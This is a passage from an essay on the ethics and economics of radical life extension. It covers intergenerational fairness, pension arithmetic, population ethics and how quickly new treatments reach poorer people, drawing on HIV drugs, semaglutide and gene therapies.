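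By this standard, the woman of 30 has no complaint if she will get her own turn, and longer lives could even give her a longer one. Suppose that in the evenly aged society where everyone lives to 80, one person in eight has a senior job, employers promote by age and everyone retires at 65. Each person then has a senior job for ten years, from 55 to 65. If everyone lived to 160 and retired at 130, with the same share of people in senior jobs, each would have one for 20 years, from 110 to 130. But someone who started work at 20 would wait 90 years for it instead of 35.

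The change from one society to the other could be much less fair. Suppose that rejuvenation arrived, the retirement age rose from 65 to 130 at once, and the number of senior jobs stayed the same. People aged 55 to 65 on that day would keep their senior jobs until they were 130, and nobody else would get one for 65 years. After that, each person would have a senior job from 120 to 130. A woman who was 55 when the treatment arrived would hold a senior job for 75 years, while her 54-year-old colleague would hold one for ten, though both would live to 160. On the complete-life view this is plainly unfair. A ten-year limit on each senior job would prevent it.

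A promise of later compensation is also weak if people must wait centuries for it. In scenario C, 39% of people would die before collecting compensation due in 500 years.

The economist Alan Williams applied the complete-life idea to health care. His *Intergenerational Equity* (1997) described the common feeling that everyone is entitled to a "fair innings", a cricket phrase that here means a normal span of health, such as 70 years. On this view, people who die sooner have missed something they were due, and people who live longer are "living on borrowed time". *Inequalities in Health and Intergenerational Equity* (1999) adds that lifespan alone is not enough to judge by, since some people reach 70 after decades of illness.

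If a hospital could save only one of our two people, the fair innings argument would favour the woman of 30, because the man has already lived 80 years longer than the norm. One could argue that he has also had a fair innings in his job after 90 years. But these judgements depend on what is normal. Once most people live to 150, he has had no extra years, and a person who dies at 85 has lost 65 years that others get. Hazra and colleagues (2018) dispute that greater longevity unfairly burdens younger generations even at today's lifespans.

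### Planning a life without knowing your age

The American philosopher Norman Daniels pointed out that age differs from race and sex because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age. A society that treats the old and the young differently may therefore treat everybody the same over time. Under his "prudential lifespan account," the fair division between age groups is the one a sensible person would choose if she had to spread a fair share of resources over her own life without knowing how old she was.

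A planner who expected to live for 160 years would probably not choose to spend 90 of them waiting for responsibility. She would want a house while she had young children and interesting work early enough to build her skills, and she would give up some of her later years in senior jobs to get them. Daniels's account therefore gives the woman of 30 a better case than the complete-life view does. It would support term limits and taxes that encouraged old owners of large houses to move, but not evicting the man, because the planner would also want to be secure in her own home at 150.

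Bidadanure adds two minimum standards to Daniels's account. According to Grace Clover's review of *Justice Across Ages*, institutions must keep everyone above an absolute threshold that spares them from deprivation, and above an age-related threshold, the "normal opportunity range". The age-related threshold would protect the young less well in a long-lived society. If people normally remained trainees until they were 90, a trainee of 30 would have all the opportunities that were normal for her age. Some critics would rather base the minimum on what any human being needs for a dignified life, which would not fall as customs changed.

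The Canadian philosopher Dennis McKerlie thought that inequality between young and old can matter at a given moment, even if their lives are equal overall. He imagined elderly people in a crowded retirement home next door to middle-aged people in luxury flats. The elderly once lived in the flats, and the middle-aged will one day move to the home, so their whole lives are equal, yet the inequality still seems wrong. On his view, the gap between the man of 150 and the woman of 30 is a reason to act now, even if she will catch up.

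Longer lives make this view more attractive, because the woman might spend longer waiting than people now spend alive. But it has the awkward result that society should help a group that is badly off now even if its members have had much better lives overall than other people. McKerlie's critics also complain that he pays little attention to whether people brought their situation on themselves. If the man of 150 had spent all his money, the view could require a woman of 30, who had enjoyed far less, to support him.

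Bidadanure shares the worry about the retirement home but explains it differently. She thinks young and old people should be able to treat one another as equals, which rules out domination and contempt but not every difference in wealth. The woman of 30 could rent a smaller house and still be the man's equal, but not if people over 100 were her landlords, her employers and nearly all her legislators. Bidadanure has argued for reserving some seats in parliament for young people, and the case would be much stronger in a society where adults under 40 made up 2% of the electorate.

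### When people born a few years apart have very different lifespans

All of these theories work best if everyone passes through the same stages of life. A treatment for ageing could break that assumption. Suppose a drug lets people live to 150, but only if they start it before 60. A woman of 59 takes it, while her neighbour of 61 is too old and dies at 85.

Daniels's planner cannot choose one plan that suits both neighbours. Someone who will die at 85 wants her good years early and a pension at 65. Someone who will live to 150 can wait, and wants to spread her money over much more time. A rule that makes people wait their turn is fair only if they live long enough to get it. Mulkeen (2023) describes another of Bidadanure's principles, that each generation should be left no worse off than the one before it. Both neighbours could easily meet that standard, yet the older one would still have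 lost 65 years of life by being born two years too soon.

The mistake could be costly in a pension system. If both women could retire at 65 after paying in for 45 years, the older one would draw a pension for 20 years and the younger one for 85. If the government protected its budget by raising the pension age to 110 for everyone, the older neighbour would pay in until she died and receive nothing. Pension rules would have to depend on people's health or whether they had received treatment, rather than on their date of birth.

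### The arithmetic of retirement

If everyone starts work at 20, retires at age R and dies at age D, the number of retired years for each working year is

(D − R) / (R − 20)

Someone who works from 20 to 65 and dies at 85 spends 20 years retired and 45 working, a ratio of 0.44. In a population with equal numbers of people at every age up to 85, there are 0.44 retired people for each worker. If workers' contributions fund a pension of half the average wage for each retired person, each worker has to contribute 22% of their wage.

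| Everyone dies at | Retired years per working year, retiring at 65 | Contribution needed | Retirement age that keeps the ratio at 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.44 | 22% | 65 |
| 95 | 0.67 | 33% | 72 |
| 150 | 1.9 | 94% | 110 |
| 1,000 | 21 | More than ten times the wage | 698 |

Keeping the ratio of working years to retired years constant means working for about seven of every ten extra years. People who lived to 150 would work for 90 years and be retired for 40, both twice as long as now. If they still retired at 65, the pension system would fail, since nobody can contribute 94% of their wage.

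Some people could avoid this through private saving. A woman who saved 41% of her pay for 45 years, at 2% interest after inflation, could then live on the interest forever without lowering her standard of living. But not everyone could do this at once. If people lived to 150 and retired at 65, nearly two thirds of adults would be retired, and the remaining third and their machines would have to produce everything that everyone consumed.

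If people did keep working, the young would gain. Kuruc and Manley imagine 20 more healthy years, all spent working. Working lives would rise from 40 years to 60, giving 50% more workers in a population only 25% larger. They put the gain in income per person at 25%, but 1.5 divided by 1.25 is 1.2, so it should be 20%. If everyone still retired at today's age, the same output would have to support 25% more people, and income per person would fall by 20%. Continuing to work would therefore be part of what the long-lived owed the young, but it would also keep them in jobs that young people wanted.

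### Do older workers take young people's jobs?

European governments once encouraged early retirement partly to make room for the young. A 2010 comparison of 12 countries by the economists Jonathan Gruber and David Wise found no sign that this had helped. When more older people worked, young people were, if anything, more likely to have jobs. The number of jobs in a country isn't fixed, because older workers spend their wages, which creates work for others.

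Within a single firm, though, older workers who stay on can hold back younger ones. Italy sharply raised its pension age at the end of 2011, which made many people who had been about to retire keep working. Tito Boeri and colleagues found that the firms with more of these workers hired fewer young people. Nicola Bianchi and colleagues found that younger coworkers had slower wage growth and fewer promotions, mainly in firms with little room to promote people. American law schools after the end of mandatory retirement are another example.

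Both findings can be true. Longer careers would probably not leave young people unemployed, but could keep them in junior jobs for much longer, especially in firms and universities that were not growing. The evidence covers delays of only a few years, far less than an extra 45 years of work.

In reply to a version of this worry about science, Kuruc and Manley point out that a larger and richer society would have more senior research posts. But it would also have more people competing for them. In the example of the senior jobs, the number of posts kept pace with the population, and people still waited 90 years. Growth would shorten the wait only if the number of good posts grew faster than the number of people who wanted them.

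### Fewer new people

When the population can't grow, longer lives leave room for fewer people to be born. If Earth held ten billion people at a time, the next thousand years would have room for 125 billion lives of 80 years or ten billion lives of 1,000 years. Both come to ten trillion years of life, so the choice is whether to divide those years among many people or few.

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that newcomers had a value of their own. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that a society that abolished death would also have to abolish births, leaving a world of old people with no youth and no surprises. Each child sees the world for the first time and wonders at things that adults have stopped noticing. Older people could not replace this by staying healthy, because they would still remember what they had already seen.

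Jonas's argument is strongest against a world with no births. With lives of 1,000 years, ten billion people could still have ten million babies a year, slightly more than were born in China in 2024. The children might suffer more than the culture. A town of 10,000 people would have ten births a year instead of 125, and the children would grow up among adults, with few friends their own age.

MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, makes a similar case against a much smaller change. He compares two worlds with the same constant population, one where healthy people live to 80 and one where they live to 100. Over 500 years, a quarter more people would live in the first world. He thinks that world is better because the "new blood" of children and immigrants does more for a culture than extra old people do, just as universities gain more from hiring young professors than they lose by retiring old ones.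 He also claims that 20 more pleasant years add nothing to the value of a life that was already full, much as discovering another Rembrandt would not make Rembrandt a greater painter.

Many people would reject the claim about full lives, and MacLean admits that our idea of a full life depends on how long people usually live. His argument about new blood rests mostly on judgement, but it has some support from the fields of biomedical research that newcomers revived. Han and de Magalhães (2026), in *The ethics case for longevity science*, reply that institutions can bring renewal without death, and point to Germany and the Nordic countries, which have stayed inventive as their populations aged. But half the people there are under 50, so these countries are weak evidence about a society whose median voter is 89.

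### Singer's argument against the drug

In 1991 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that scientists should not develop a drug that doubled the human lifespan. Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells* gives an illustration of his reasoning. On a scale of 0 to 10, people have a happiness of 5 for their first 75 years. The drug gives them another 75 years with the health of someone in their sixties, at a happiness of 4. Governments hold the population constant either way, so over a period of 150 years either one billion people live long lives or two billion live short ones:

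With the drug: 1 billion × 150 years × 4.5 = 675 billion

Without it: 2 billion × 75 years × 5 = 750 billion

Each long-lived person has 675 units of happiness, compared with 375 for each short-lived person, but total happiness is smaller when people live longer. Singer, who judged actions by the total happiness they produce, concluded that research on the drug should stop.

The result depends entirely on the drop from 5 to 4. If the later years were as happy as the earlier ones, the totals would be equal, and if they were happier, the drug would give the higher total. Singer thought that people would lose the freshness of youth as well as some of their health, and rejuvenation might restore only the health. But in *Superlongevity and utilitarianism* (2007), the philosopher Mark Walker objects that surveys find people happiest, on average, late in life. He adds that the happiest people would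 be the most likely to take the drug, which would raise the total further.

The Australian philosopher Russell Blackford rejects judging outcomes by their total happiness. In *Double your life span* (2007), he argues that everyone who takes the drug is better off than they would have been without it, so there is nobody to feel sorry for. He also imagines a kind god choosing between a world of one billion people with a happiness of 6 and a world of six billion with a happiness of 1.5. The second world has the larger total, nine billion against six, but Blackford expects the god to choose the first because what matters is that the people who exist live well.

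Singer later became much more supportive of research on ageing. Singer (2012) noted that people who never exist cannot know what they are missing, and argued that even a small chance of success made the research a better investment than areas of medicine that received far more funding.

### Does anyone lose by not being born?

*Life Extension versus Replacement* (Arrhenius 2008) compares two futures in which every year of life is equally good, to isolate the choice between extending lives and replacing people. In one, five billion people live for 100 years, and then another five billion replace them and live for 100 years. In the other, the first five billion live for 200 years.

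Several theories say how good each future is. If we count one unit of welfare for each year of life, their totals are as follows:

| How to value a future | Two sets of five billion, 100 years each | One set of five billion, 200 years each |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 1,000 billion | 1,000 billion |
| Average welfare per person | 100 | 200 |
| Total, minus 20 for each person who lives | 800 billion | 900 billion |
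| Total, minus what anyone loses compared with the other future | 500 billion | 1,000 billion |

The third method is critical-level utilitarianism, which the philosopher John Broome has defended. Each life adds its welfare minus a fixed level, here 20, to the total, so a given amount of welfare is worth more when fewer people share it. Arrhenius shows that this has the ugly consequence that it can be better to add a few people who suffer terribly than many people with pleasant lives. Adding 1,000 people whose pleasant lives are each worth 19 lowers the total by 1,000, while adding ten people whose lives are so full of suffering that each is worth −50 lowers it by only 700.

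The fourth method, which Arrhenius calls comparativism, captures the reply that the unborn lose nothing. On this view, people who exist in both futures are harmed if they get the one that is worse for them. The first five billion exist in both, and each loses 100 years without treatment. The second five billion exist in only one, so staying unborn doesn't harm them.

Comparativism can still favour replacement if there are enough new people. Suppose ten people could each have either a long life worth 10, for a total of 100, or a short life worth 1 alongside 200 new people whose lives are also worth 1. The second outcome has a total welfare of 210, and subtracting the 90 that the ten people lose leaves 120, which is still more than 100. To avoid this, we could hold that no number of new lives outweighs a loss to existing people, but then a pinprick to one person would outweigh the happiness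 of billions of future people. Arrhenius doubts that there is an acceptable middle way. Masny (2025), in *Extension and replacement*, agrees that a fully compelling defence of longer lives over new ones is hard to find, and proposes a new defence.

Comparativism also gives no reason to favour long lives once everyone now alive has died. If we compare two possible societies in the year 4000, no one would exist in both, so nobody would be worse off for living in one rather than the other. Comparativism therefore supports treating people who are already alive, but not keeping a society of long-lived people forever.

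Han and de Magalhães make a simpler version of the reply. They argue that ageing harms real people now, whereas the claims of people who might exist later are uncertain and depend on what we choose. Cutas (2008) argues in *Life extension, overpopulation and the right to life* that people have a right not to lose a meaningful life against their will, and that fear of overpopulation cannot override it. Both arguments give convincing reasons not to let people die to make room for others. But if the unborn never have any claim on us, it would also be acceptable for everyone alive to take the treatment and never have another child, and most people think it would be a loss if no more children were born.

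Kuruc and Manley argue that longer lives are good on almost any theory of population ethics, because they add years of life without adding people. They also note that a longer life is less likely to be bad overall, just as a large hand of cards is less likely than a small one to be mostly diamonds. The argument works well when the number of births stays the same, as they assume. But if a crowded world had to give up one birth for every 80 years it added to other people's lives, the total years lived would stay the same, and the theories would disagree again.

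The public seems to prefer longer lives up to a point. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes a survey in which Julian Savulescu, Brian Earp and colleagues asked 198 people in Britain to choose between possible worlds. Respondents preferred a world of 2 million people who lived to 100 to one of 64 million who lived to 75, by 69% to 31%, though the more populous world had 24 times as many total years of life. The preference began to reverse when lives reached 150 years. The survey was small and unpublished, but it suggests that people value reaching a full old age more than extra years without limit.

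### Making people choose between treatment and children

People who put the living first still need a plan in case the population grows too large. Han and de Magalhães would rather limit births than withhold treatment. In Orbiter's *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension*, John K. Davis, a philosopher at California State University, Fullerton, describes his policy of "Forced Choice", under which people could have life extension only if they accepted a limit on how many children they had. Anyone who declined the treatment could have as many as they liked.

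Davis gives two justifications for the limit. The first is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows a government to restrict people's freedom in order to stop them from harming others. Overcrowding would harm people who could not afford the treatment or did not want it. The second is that people who took the treatment would have agreed to the limit. They might complain that the government had forced the choice on them, but Davis answers that failing to get everything you want is not a harm. If it were, laws against drunk driving would harm drunk drivers.

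Davis probably exaggerates how strict the limit on births would have to be. He projects that a billion people who lived to 150 and had 1.5 children per woman would triple in number and then stay at three billion. With so few births, the population would eventually shrink, and in the earlier example, where nobody died at all, the same birth rate only doubled the population. Davis concludes that women would have to average half a child each to keep the population from growing by more than a third. In the earlier example, the average would be about 0.9, though a younger population would need a lower one.

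Any limit on population growth would fall hardest on the first people to take the treatment. Once a population of constant size had adjusted to 160-year lives, women could have about two children each, as they could with 80-year lives. But if everyone's lifespan doubled overnight, a government that allowed no growth would have to forbid births for the 80 years in which nobody died. People in their twenties would lose the chance to have children when they wanted them, while people of 60 who already had families would get the extra years without that loss. That would be unfair on the complete-life view, unless the government allowed some growth so that the young could have children too.

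Enforcement raises a harder moral problem. A government could stop treating people who had too many children, but then they would age and die because they had a baby. Davis answers that people may have a right only to the medical help they need for a normal lifespan. This fits badly with his book *New Methuselahs*, which, according to Agar's review, compares refusing life extension to disconnecting yourself from a life-support machine. Agar rejects the comparison, but anyone who accepts it should think that withdrawing the treatment is a little like switching off the machine. A government with the power to withdraw treatment could also use it for other purposes, such as punishing its critics.

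Davis's earlier arithmetic also favoured letting people have both treatment and children. *Life-extension and the malthusian objection* argued that refusing treatment to those who want it would take away more years of life than overcrowding could justify. Reason describes his example of 100 people, of whom 31 want both, 19 would take treatment and give up children, and 50 would choose children and a normal life. Treatment adds 500 years, so the 31 have 15,500 years at stake, compared with 14,500 for the other 69. Davis guessed these numbers, and the totals would swap if just two of the 31 were willing to give up children.

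In *Life Extension and Overpopulation*, Davis and Shahin Davoudpour reject the objection that developing radical life extension would be wrong because societies will probably fail to impose any limit. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* takes the opposite side, suggesting that people might reasonably give up the treatment out of love, to avoid risking restrictions on births.

A milder policy would be to charge for the cost of extra people instead of forbidding them. Kuruc and Manley suggest that if population growth ever became harmful, people who chose not to age could be required to make up for the damage, for instance by paying for it. A charge would leave the decision to each family and threaten no one's life, but the rich could pay it easily, while the poor might have to give up either the treatment or having children.

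## Who would get treatment first, and how long would others wait?

A charge on long-lived families would make sense only if everyone could get the treatment, and at first most people probably couldn't. The philosopher Blake points out in *Life Extension and Civic Virtue* (2025) that rich people already have better access than poor people to new diabetes drugs and cancer medicines. They also already live longer.

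### Money already buys years

Chetty and colleagues (2016), in *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States, 2001-2014*, matched US tax records with death records to estimate how long 40-year-olds at each income level would live. The richest 1% lived longer than the poorest 1%, by 14.6 years for men and 10.1 years for women. Between 2001 and 2014, men's life expectancy rose by 2.34 years in the top 5% and by 0.32 years in the bottom 5%. At that pace, the gap between those two groups would take 64 years to widen by ten years. A drug that gave ten more years only to people who could afford it would widen the gap between rich and poor by as much within one lifetime.

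Newer American figures use different measures and give mixed evidence on whether the gap is still growing. Researchers at UMass Boston and the National Council on Aging found that between 2018 and 2022, the poorest fifth of older Americans by wealth died nine years earlier on average than the richest fifth. Part of that gap probably exists because long illnesses use up people's savings. In California, the gap in life expectancy between the richest and poorest quarters of neighbourhoods was 5.77 years in 2024, barely more than the 5.63 years of 2019, according to CIDRAP's *Life expectancy didn't return to baseline after COVID pandemic, data suggest*. *Health inequality in the US* (Salerno, Börsch-Supan and Coile, 2025) found that among Americans aged 65 to 79, the link between income and health had strengthened somewhat for women since the 1990s but not for men.

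Public health care doesn't remove the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor. Sweden covers everyone, and Swedes at every income level live longer than they did in the 1960s, yet the gap has grown steadily, according to *The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades*. In Spain it is as much as eight years (Europa Press, *La renta marca hasta ocho años de diferencia*, 2026). But the gap is larger in the United States than in Europe. Brown University's *Even the richest Americans face shorter lifespans than their European counterparts* (2025) reports that, in some comparisons, the wealthiest Americans survive only about as well as the poorest people in Germany, France and the Netherlands.

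Differences between countries are even larger. According to WHO's *World report on social determinants of health equity, 2025* (2025), people in the country with the highest life expectancy live 33 years longer on average than people in the country with the lowest. The report attributes most of such gaps to housing, education and work. Among poor Americans, Chetty and colleagues found that life expectancy varied by about 4.5 years from place to place, and that these differences correlated with smoking but not with access to medical care. Even a free drug for ageing would therefore be unlikely to close today's gap, and an expensive one would add to it.

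### What decides the length of the wait

The access gap is the time between when the first people receive a treatment and when most people can get it. It depends partly on the type of treatment. A factory can make millions of pills for a few cents each, but some gene therapies require technicians to process each patient's own cells, so the ten-thousandth treatment may cost nearly as much as the tenth.

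Patents keep the price of a pill far above the cost of making it. They usually last 20 years from filing, but companies file long before their trials finish, so a new drug often has about a decade of sales without competitors. Buyers have to pay for repeat doses every year. A one-off treatment can cost less over a lifetime, but someone has to pay the whole price at the start, and an insurer may hesitate if the patient could switch to another insurer the following year.

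The US Food and Drug Administration has no established route for approving a drug against ageing itself, so a company has to win approval for a particular disease. Doctors can then prescribe the drug to anyone, but insurers usually won't pay for healthy people to take it. The rich can buy it themselves, while everyone else has to wait. Such limits on coverage can last for decades. A 2003 law barred Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, from covering drugs for weight loss, and Congress had still not repealed it more than twenty years later.

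Going first can be a disadvantage. In *From snake oil to biohacking*, Bozrova (2026) writes that the most advanced anti-ageing treatments on sale today are available only to the very wealthy and almost always prove to be quackery. Early buyers of an effective treatment would also risk undiscovered side effects.

### HIV drugs: twenty years

An effective combination of antiretroviral drugs for HIV appeared in 1996 and cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year. Within four years, the death rate from AIDS-related illnesses in rich countries had fallen by 84%. Five years after the launch, only 2% of patients in developing countries were getting the drugs, according to Tweel's *A Dollar A Day*, a history written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

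Under pressure from activists, companies then cut the price to about $1,000 a year for selected projects in poor countries by 2001. Generic manufacturers brought the price down to about $350 by 2003, and it reached $140 by 2005 with help from the Clinton Health Access Initiative. By 2018, most of the common combinations cost under $100 a year in sub-Saharan Africa (UNAIDS's *Big drops in the cost of antiretroviral medicines* (2021)).

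Patients got the drugs much later than the price cuts would suggest. The figures in UNAIDS's *Global HIV statistics* (2026) imply that 23% of people with HIV were on treatment in 2010, 47% in 2015 and 78% in 2025. Half had it by about 2016, so the access gap was about 20 years. The drugs had been cheap for more than half of that time, but the work of finding patients, building clinics and raising money remained.

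Finding the people who need treatment would be easier for ageing than for HIV, because people know they are ageing without a test. Of the 8.9 million people with HIV who still go untreated, about 5 million don't know they have it. In eastern and southern Africa, the region with the most patients, 85% of people with HIV now get treatment, compared with 80% in western and central Europe and North America. Poor countries can catch up when someone pays for treatment, but international funding for HIV fell by 18% in 2025.

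Treating ageing everywhere would cost far more than treating HIV. Bozrova cites a WHO projection of 1.4 billion people over 60 by 2030. Even at $100 a year each, treating them would cost $140 billion a year, about eight times the $17.6 billion that low- and middle-income countries had for HIV in 2025.

The generic drugs also depended on circumstances that have since changed. Brazil's constitution gives citizens a right to health care, so its government bought HIV drugs in bulk, which created a market for low-cost producers. India granted patents only on ways of making medicines, not on the medicines themselves, and the Indian company Cipla had been working out how to copy HIV drugs since 1992. When South Africa passed a law in 1997 to get cheaper drugs, 39 pharmaceutical companies sued, with American support until President Clinton withdrew it in 1999 after protests. But world trade rules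 have required India to grant patents on medicines since 2005. Indian companies could copy a new ageing drug before its patent expired only if the owner licensed it or a government overrode the patent.

Patent owners sometimes license early. Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV for six months, won US approval in June 2025 at a list price of about $28,000 a year. Its maker, Gilead, had already licensed six generic manufacturers to supply poorer countries, and some have promised a version for about $40 a year from 2027. If they do, the price will have fallen in two years instead of nine. But by the end of March 2026, only just over 6,000 people in five African countries were receiving the drug, while UNAIDS estimates that 20 million people need preventive medicines of this kind (Positively Positive (2026)).

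### Weight-loss drugs: cheap in India before America

Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates a gut hormone called GLP-1 that reduces appetite. US regulators approved it for diabetes in 2017 and for weight loss in 2021, and the list price of the weight-loss version was about $1,350 a month. In November 2025 its maker, Novo Nordisk, cut the price for Americans who pay for it themselves from $499 a month to $349, and agreed with the Trump administration to a Medicare price of $245. Around the same time, about one in eight American adults said in a poll by the health research group KFF that they were taking a GLP-1 drug.

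The main patent on semaglutide expired in India, China and Brazil in March 2026, while US patents should last into the early 2030s. Indian companies now sell generic versions for a fraction of the branded price (Jomard, *The GLP-1 Patent Split*, 2026), and the drug has begun to spread beyond the rich in India (Mohan, *No longer just for the rich*, 2026). In July, Canada approved a generic Ozempic from the South African company Aspen (Reuters, *Aspen Pharmacare wins Canada approval for generic Ozempic after Novo patent expiry*, 2026). South Africa itself was still reviewing 12 applications for Wegovy alternatives that month (Reuters, *South Africa reviews 12 Wegovy alternative applications*, 2026). Indian manufacturers are pushing into Latin America and the rest of Africa (Business Standard, *Indian drugmakers take generic semaglutide battle to overseas markets*, 2026).

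So the wait for a cheap version was about nine years in India and will be about fifteen in the United States. Unusually, patients in a poorer country can buy the low-cost version first, but most of them may still not get it. The World Health Organization projected in December 2025 that GLP-1 drugs would reach fewer than 10% of the people who could benefit by 2030, even if production grew rapidly. Verma (2026), in *Why generic obesity drugs are unlikely to help those who need them*, expects drug companies to keep access difficult in poorer countries, which bear more of the burden of metabolic disease.

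### Gene therapies: no end in sight

European regulators approved their first gene therapy, Glybera, in 2012, and it went on sale at about $1 million. Its maker withdrew it from the market in 2017 after selling one treatment. Later gene therapies have cost more. Zolgensma, a single infusion for babies with a deadly muscle-wasting disease, cost $2.1 million at its US launch in 2019, and Hemgenix, for haemophilia, cost $3.5 million in 2022. Thousands of children have received Zolgensma, and its owner, Novartis, set up a lottery for up to 100 free doses a year in countries where it was not yet approved.

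Treatments made from a patient's own cells spread even more slowly. Casgevy, which US regulators approved for sickle cell disease in December 2023, costs $2.2 million. Doctors collect the patient's blood stem cells, a laboratory edits them, and the patient has chemotherapy before getting them back. Nearly two years after Casgevy went on the market, fewer than 100 people had received the edited cells. Nearly eight million people have sickle cell disease, most of them in Africa, where hardly any hospitals could carry out the procedure even if the cells were free.

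These prices are high partly because a company has to recover its costs from a few hundred or a few thousand patients. A gene therapy for ageing would have billions of potential customers, which should push its price down. But the price would have to fall a long way, because treating 1.4 billion people at $2 million each would cost $2,800 trillion, more than 20 times what the world produces in a year.

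| | HIV drugs | Semaglutide | Gene therapies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First on sale | 1996 | 2017 | 2012 |
| Early price | $10,000–15,000 a year | Up to $1,350 a month in the US | About $1 million |
| Recent price | Under $100 a year in Africa | $349 a month in the US, far less in India | $2 million or more |
| Share reached | 2% in developing countries after five years, 78% worldwide by 2025 | One US adult in eight, projected under 10% of those who could benefit worldwide by 2030 | Fewer than 100 people for Casgevy in two years |
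| Closest ageing treatment | A new pill that slows ageing | An injection that people take for life | Reprogramming delivered by a virus |

### Which precedent would ageing follow?

The wait might be shortest for drugs that already exist. Rapamycin and some SGLT2 inhibitors, two of the treatments in the San Antonio trial, are available as generics in many countries. If they slowed ageing, patents would not delay access, but regulators, insurers and clinics would. A new pill would be more like the HIV drugs and stay expensive for a decade unless its owner licensed it early.

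The kind of reprogramming Life Biosciences is testing in the eye looks expensive, because it is a gene therapy that uses a virus to carry the genes. Rejuvenation also has to be repeatable, but patients tend to develop antibodies to such viruses, which makes a second dose difficult. The company's treatment might avoid this problem by using doxycycline, an old and very cheap antibiotic, to switch the genes on. In principle, patients could follow one costly injection with many cheap rounds of the antibiotic, though nobody has tried this over decades.

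Messenger RNA, the material in some Covid vaccines, could be cheaper still, because a factory can make the same product for everyone. But it disappears from the body within days, so patients would need regular doses. Governments can distribute such a product quickly when they are frightened. By the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid vaccination campaigns began, more than half of the world's people had received a dose of a Covid vaccine, but fewer than one in ten had in low-income countries.

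I expect the treatment in scenario A to be a pill or an injection that spreads within 10 to 20 years, and the treatment in scenario B to take longer to spread.

### Would governments pay because it saves money?

Supporters of life extension often argue that the wait would be short because governments couldn't afford to withhold treatment. People cost the state most in old age, so keeping them healthy should pay for itself.

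The best-known figure comes from the economists Andrew Scott and Martin Ellison and the biologist David Sinclair, who estimated in 2021 that slowing ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and that adding ten years would be worth $367 trillion. They started from how much extra pay people want for taking small risks of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, then 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. From this value they estimated what a year of life is worth at each age, counted healthy years as worth more than sick ones, and added up the gains from slower ageing across the population.

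Those trillions measure what longer, healthier lives are worth to the people who live them, rather than savings. Most of that value never passes through a government's budget. Kuruc and Manley more recently estimated that 20 more healthy years would raise income per person by at least 50%. That figure is closer to what a finance ministry cares about because it counts output, but the gain depends heavily on people retiring later, as the last section explained.

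An invented example shows how much a life-extending drug's effect on a government's budget depends on retirement. Suppose a government collects $12,000 a year in tax from each worker, spends $24,000 a year on the pension and routine care of each retired person, and pays $150,000 for each person's last illness. A drug then adds ten healthy years to everyone's life. The last illness still comes, but ten years later, so the government saves only the interest on its cost, about $27,000 at 2%.

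| What people do with ten extra years | Extra tax | Extra pensions and care | Saved by delaying the last illness | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay retired for all ten | $0 | $240,000 | $27,000 | $213,000 worse |
| Work for seven, retire for three | $84,000 | $72,000 | $27,000 | $39,000 better |

The seven-to-three split kept pensions affordable in the last section. Even with that split, if people took the drug for 50 years, from age 40 to 90, the savings would cover only $780 a year. That would easily buy a drug at the price of HIV treatment in Africa, but not semaglutide at $349 a month.

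In 2013 the economist Dana Goldman and colleagues projected the health of older Americans to 2060 and valued delayed ageing at $7.1 trillion over 50 years. They also found that it would greatly increase spending on public pensions and other benefits unless the government raised the eligibility ages. The gains depend on the extra years being healthy, which ordinary medicine has not reliably achieved. Euronews' *People are living longer, but not healthier, study finds* (2026) reports on the latest evidence.

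If people lived to 160 or 1,000, their last illness would come so late that its cost would hardly matter to a government. The effect on public finances would depend almost entirely on whether people kept working and on the price of each round of treatment.

Governments might still pay for the drug. They already fund cancer drugs that save no money, because voters want them. Divided among the Americans alive in 2021, the $367 trillion comes to at most about $1.1 million each, so people should be willing to pay much more in tax for the drug than it would save the state. The argument from savings is weakest in poor countries. According to WHO, 3.8 billion people have no social protection such as sick pay or child benefits. Their governments spend little on old people, so they would save little by keeping people young, and they have less money to buy the drug.

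### What a ten-year wait would cost

Suppose that half the world got a treatment ten years before the other half. Emanuele Ascani's estimate of 36.5 million lives a year, which the section on lock-in used, comes from a count of 100,000 deaths a day from age-related causes. That is a little under 60% of all deaths worldwide. If half of them happen among the people who are waiting, the toll over ten years is

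100,000 × 365 × 10 × 0.5 = 182.5 million deaths.

This is close to a worst case, and it rests on several assumptions:

- The treatment would prevent every age-related death from the first day.
- The waiting half would have half of the deaths. If the poorer half of the world waited, its younger population would probably have fewer. A share of 40% would give 146 million.
- The daily count would stay the same. It is likely to rise as the world ages, and growth of 2% a year would bring the total to about 200 million.
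- Nobody in the waiting half would get anything until the ten years were up. If access spread steadily from nobody to everyone over the decade, the toll would be about 91 million.
- Everyone who was offered the treatment would take it.

The count is also uncertain, because nearly a third of countries have never reported causes of death to WHO and only a third supply high-quality data on mortality.

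The most important assumption is what the treatment does, and the death rates used earlier allow a rough correction for it. Restoring an 80-year-old man to his condition at 60 would cut his yearly risk of death by 82%. A drug that only slowed ageing, as in scenario A, would prevent about 12% of deaths in the first ten years of use, whatever people's starting age.

| What the waiting half goes without | Deaths it would have prevented in ten years | Toll of the wait |
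|---|---|---|
| A drug that slows ageing (scenario A) | 12% | 23 million |
| Rejuvenation by 20 years | 82% | 150 million |
| An end to all age-related deaths | 100% | 183 million |

If the wait were as long as it was for HIV drugs, the figures for the two stronger treatments would roughly double. The toll for the drug that slows ageing would more than double, because its effect builds up over time. Most of the harm from waiting for this drug would come long after the wait ended. A 40-year-old who started it ten years late would lose about three of the roughly ten extra years it could have given him. His death, four decades later, would not appear in the table.

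## Would the first to live longer stay ahead, and would that justify holding treatment back?

Today people lose their fortunes when they die, and their heirs seldom keep a large one together for long. If the rich got treatment first, they might keep their wealth for centuries while it grew. People who survived the wait for treatment would then live alongside them.

### How death breaks up a fortune

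If a fortune grows two percentage points a year faster than the economy, even after its owner's spending, it will be about 7 times as large relative to the economy after a century (1.02^100) and about 52 times as large after two.

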